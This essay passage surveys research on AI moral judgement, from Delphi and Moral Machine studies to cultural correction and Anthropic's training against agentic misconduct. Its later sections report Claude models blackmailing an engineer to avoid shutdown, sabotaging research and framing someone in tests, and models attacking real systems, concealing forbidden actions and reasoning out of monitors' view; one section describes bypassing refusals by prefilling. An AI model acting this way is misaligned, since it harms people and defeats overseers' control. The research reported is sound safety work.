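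The public soon found Delphi's weaknesses. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and within days the website carried a disclaimer. Delphi had trouble judging unlawful acts too. Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes the researchers' own example, that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light.

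To measure bias, the team combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, most often those about poor or homeless people or people from regions in conflict. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", disagreement fell to 0.2%. The drop suggests that some of Delphi's answers described the world as it is rather than as it should be, though the researchers counted every disagreement as bias. Text contains both what people do and what they approve of, and a system that learns from it has to separate the two. The Etzionis had raised the same problem about cars that learn from drivers.

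Delphi's accuracy on the customs of other cultures was uneven. It correctly labelled kissing on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

The researchers tried two fixes. They collected people's verdicts on about 78,000 queries from the public and trained an improved version of Delphi on them, which cut disagreement with the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. They also built a hybrid that combines Delphi with written rules. Given "mass genocide for the greater good", the hybrid breaks the phrase into parts and gets Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from ten general principles, such as "do not kill", and marks which verdicts contradict one another. It then discards as few verdicts as it can to reach a conclusion. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% better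 on morally extreme queries and 2% worse on ordinary ones. The ten principles don't capture all of morality, but they can catch mistakes that people would hardly ever make, much as Waymo's safety layer does on the road.

Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Its success is also compatible with the view that moral judgement cannot be codified, since nobody has extracted a finite list of rules from Delphi. But Delphi is a computable function, and it came close to American crowdworkers' judgements of short descriptions of everyday acts. The inheritance argument holds only if no computable function can do this.

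### How size changes the answers

Delphi's developers concluded from GPT-3's low score that language models need explicit moral lessons. But later models without Delphi's special training have come closer to people's answers as they have grown larger. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 configurations on Moral Machine dilemmas. A configuration is a particular version or mode of a model, for example with or without written reasoning before the answer. The models ranged from 270 million to a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

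Each configuration answered 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. From the answers, Takemoto calculated an AMCE for each of the survey's nine factors and measured the distance from the average human values:

*D* = √((*m*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub>)² + … + (*m*<sub>9</sub> − *h*<sub>9</sub>)²)

where each *m* is the model's AMCE and each *h* is the human one. The distance fell with model size, *S*, roughly as

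*D* ∝ *S*^−0.10

A model ten times as large therefore has 10^−0.10, or about 79%, of the distance. Halving the distance takes a model 2^10, or about a thousand, times as large, so a trillion-parameter model would have to grow to a quadrillion parameters. This increase is sensitive to the exponent, which has a standard error of 0.01. It would be about 550 times with an exponent of 0.11 and about 2,200 times with an exponent of 0.09.

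The fit has an *R*² of 0.50, so model size accounts for half of the variation in distance when both are on logarithmic scales. Even after allowing for differences between model families, a typical model deviates from the trend by about as much as a tenfold change in size would shift its predicted distance, so a good small model can match a mediocre one ten times its size. A formula in which each tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by a fixed amount fits almost as well, with an *R*² of 0.47. The shape of the curve is therefore uncertain, and extrapolating it to a quadrillion parameters is guesswork.

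Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering came closer to the human average, especially small models. By Takemoto's fitted equation, reasoning cut the distance from that average by about 30% at one billion parameters and made almost no difference at a trillion. These measurements support only the claim that reasoning moved the answers closer to those of people who visited a website. Takemoto reads them more broadly, as a sign that reasoning improves moral judgement.

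Those visitors are a questionable target, since they were disproportionately young men and could not choose equal treatment. A model that matched them perfectly on eight factors but ignored age, as German law requires of a car, would have a distance of about 0.49 from them, which is the human AMCE for age. Dropping their biases about sex, fitness and status as well would increase that distance. For comparison, Takemoto's trend puts a trillion-parameter model at about 0.7.

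It is also unclear how the larger models got closer. Companies rarely disclose their training data, and Takemoto had to use outside estimates for the size of closed models. He argues that models could not have memorised the dilemmas, because his software generated them from a vast number of combinations. But the survey's findings are famous, and a large model may have learned from news stories that people prefer to save the young. That would still be learning from a culture's written record, but learning what a survey found is not quite the same as acquiring a moral intuition.

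### Where people are divided

A worldwide average hides the differences between countries that the Moral Machine experiment found. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) translated 460 dilemmas into 107 languages, with the two options in both orders, and called the collection MultiTP. They tested 19 models on it and recorded how often each one spared humans over pets, more people over fewer, women over men, and the young, the fit and the high-status over others. They then scored how closely these six percentages matched the choices of people in countries where each language is spoken, from 0 for a perfect match to √6 (about 2.45) for the worst possible one.

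Only three of the 19 models, all from Meta's Llama family, had an overall score below 0.6. A score of 0.6 is equivalent to being off by about 25 percentage points on every factor. Most of the models therefore matched people poorly, but they did not do worse in less widely spoken languages. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest match, scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish.

The model's answers varied by language, but not along obvious cultural lines. When the researchers grouped languages by the model's choices, English was with Finnish and Chinese, and Hungarian was with Kazakh and Uyghur. Some of the variation probably comes from wording. The researchers used Google Translate for the translations, and when they phrased the same dilemma five ways for two of the Llama models, the models gave the same answer to at least four of the five versions in about three quarters of cases.

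The models that matched people worst tended to have near-absolute preferences. GPT-4o Mini, the worst match, spared humans over animals every time, and the three worst-matched models favoured women, the young and people of high status much more consistently than people do. Jin and colleagues describe GPT-4o Mini's answers as lacking diversity. Part of this comes from their method, which set each model to give its most probable answer, so a slight lean in the same direction on every dilemma would show up as a 100% preference. The study also compared a single chooser with a crowd, and many individual visitors to the Moral Machine may have been just as rigid.

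A short calculation shows that there are two ways to match a divided public. Moral Machine visitors spared the young about 75% of the time. A machine that always spares the young will agree with a randomly chosen visitor's decision 75% of the time. A machine that spares the young at random in 75% of cases will reproduce the public's percentages exactly, but its chance of agreeing with any one decision is only

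0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

MultiTP gives a higher score to a machine that chooses at random, with odds that match survey responses, whereas most tests of accuracy, including Delphi's, favour one that always gives the majority's answer. The difference matters for driverless cars. If every car runs the same software and always spares the young, old people are sacrificed whenever a car must choose between the two, whereas human drivers would vary. Choosing at random spreads the danger more widely, but a pensioner's survival then depends on chance, with the odds set by a survey.

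Newer models often refused to answer. They would choose between people and pets, or between more lives and fewer, but tended to avoid choosing by sex. Jin and colleagues got round this by starting the reply with "it should save" and letting the model finish it. In four models they also suppressed the internal mechanism behind refusals, and the answers then moved closer to the human ones. This approach counts refusal as a failure to match people. But nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted men and women treated equally when that was an option, so a model that refuses to choose by sex may be closer to public opinion than one that chooses.

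### Correcting a model for a country

Models should describe a society's morals more accurately if the written record covers that society better. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested this by asking 20 models how acceptable various behaviours are in particular countries and comparing the answers with two international surveys. For the best models, the correlation with one of the surveys was about 0.90. Averaged over all the models, the correlation was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere, with the weakest results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. MultiTP, however, found no disadvantage for less widely spoken languages, but it measured which victims models spare rather than how well they can describe a society.

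Training a separate model for each country takes data and money that many countries lack. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, instead adjust a model's answers to fit a country's values without retraining it. Adding a paragraph about those values to the prompt barely changed the answers. Asking the model to answer as a particular kind of person changes them too much, because earlier research had found that such personas shift a model's moral choices much more than the same traits shift real people's.

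The researchers therefore treat the model like a small opinion poll. For each country they write four personas, one young, one middle-aged, one old and one typical of the whole country, using data from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. The model scores the dilemma once as each persona and once with no persona. The average of the four gives the direction of the correction. If the personas' errors are independent, the best fraction of the correction to apply is

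*Δ*² / (*Δ*² + *τ*²/*N*)

where *Δ* is the correction that would match the country exactly, *τ*² is the variance among the personas and *N* is their number. With four personas, *Δ* = 1 and *τ*² = 4, the best fraction is one half. If the personas agree more closely and *τ*² falls to 1, it rises to 0.8. The program cannot calculate this fraction, since *Δ* is the very thing it is trying to find. It uses a rougher rule with the same shape, moving beyond the personas' average only to the extent that two independent searches agree. Finally, it pulls each answer towards its earlier answers for the same country.

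On MultiTP dilemmas for 20 countries, this correction reduced the mismatch with people's choices by 10 to 24% in six models and by 3% in the smallest. A corrected model with 14 billion parameters was closer to people's choices than one with 70 billion. These gains are useful for a method that needs no training, but at least three-quarters of the mismatch remained in every model. The World Values Survey covers only about 66 countries, and a perfect correction would reproduce each country's prejudices. For example, a victim's status would count for more in France than in the United States.

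An engineer could instead choose the values and train a model to follow them. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) wrote one formula for a selfish player, who cares only about their own payoff, and another for a moral player, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They worked out each player's best moves in simple money games and trained a copy of GPT-4o on each set of moves. When asked about driverless cars, both copies endorsed saving the greater number. The selfish copy became less willing to buy a car that would do this when family members would be riding in it, while the moral copy's answer stayed the same. In this respect the selfish copy was more like most people in the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, who also wanted other people's cars to make the sacrifice. The experiment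 also shows that a language model can learn values written as a formula from examples, and that these values can affect its answers on a different subject.

### Examples with reasons

In all these tests, a model gives its opinion of a situation that somebody has described. Models also act, as in CPW-Drive, where one chooses lanes on a simulated motorway. The AI company Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly when they could act for themselves in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced this behaviour.

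They think the models learned the behaviour from the text they were trained on. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, which did not prepare it to act alone with software tools. They suggest that it therefore treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from science fiction about how AIs behave. Two results support this explanation. In one of the tests, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. Further training on invented stories about decent AIs also made it behave better, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

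The researchers first tried the obvious remedy of training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. They then compared these examples with other training data. The table gives the average rate of misconduct across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Misconduct |
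|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice in the last row least resembles the tests, because a human user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests, and it did better in a broader check of Claude's behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Training on cases like the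 tests was also less effective in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved there much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

These results bear on McDowell's point that pupils rely on a shared human nature to extend examples to new cases. Thousands of examples of good conduct with little explanation taught Claude surprisingly little. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They gave two models identical examples, but the models learned different values because each had first trained on documents describing different principles. As with Wittgenstein's pupil, the same lesson could be continued in different ways, so McDowell was right that the examples do not settle how to extend them. But documents and explanations supplied some of what was missing without giving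 the models a human nature.

Claude may not have learned to act for good reasons. The reasons in the training data were explanations addressed to the user, and a model can produce a good explanation that played no part in its decision, as Haidt believes people often do. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work. They ran their experiments mainly on small and medium-sized models and cannot rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't cover.

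Seven months later another Anthropic researcher gave a less encouraging assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act on its developers' values, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch such behaviour, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

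The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carry over much better than others, while Lindsey describes how alignment training often turns out. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. In that study, AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception, and the best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on larger models. But good tests already existed for these faults, whereas nobody had written a test for rolling roadblocks before a Waymo car tried to overtake one.

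### Whose decision it is

Better training would not satisfy the Australian ethicist Rob Sparrow. As BioEdge's *Can machines be moral?* (2025) explains, he imagines a son who must decide whether to keep his dying father alive or let him die so that his organs can save three other people. An app might offer the son expert ethical advice, but the decision and the responsibility for it would still be his. Because the dying man is his father, his decision also differs from the one a stranger with the same facts would face.

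Sparrow thinks that ethical authority comes from a person's character and the life they have lived. Machines have no such life and will not be capable of remorse for the foreseeable future. He writes that whatever machines decide, their decisions "will not be decisions for them". On this view, a language model that had read everything written about fathers and sons could still only imitate a son. The text would leave out having to live with the choice, which Sparrow considers essential.

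A pedestrian on a crossing, however, needs the car to stop, and her safety doesn't depend on whether the car could regret hitting her. Most driving decisions are like this. Any driver should wait for children getting off a school bus, whatever their own history, so a machine that reliably reaches the right verdict is safe without moral authority. This reply is convincing for driving, but it doesn't answer Sparrow about the son, because no verdict in that case would be right for everyone in his place.

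The reply also depends on the word "reliably". A driver who would have to live with having hurt a child has a reason to take care even in situations no instructor mentioned. Because a car has no such reason, its makers have to produce the same care through training and testing. Lindsey's account suggests they cannot yet count on training to carry over to situations they did not foresee.
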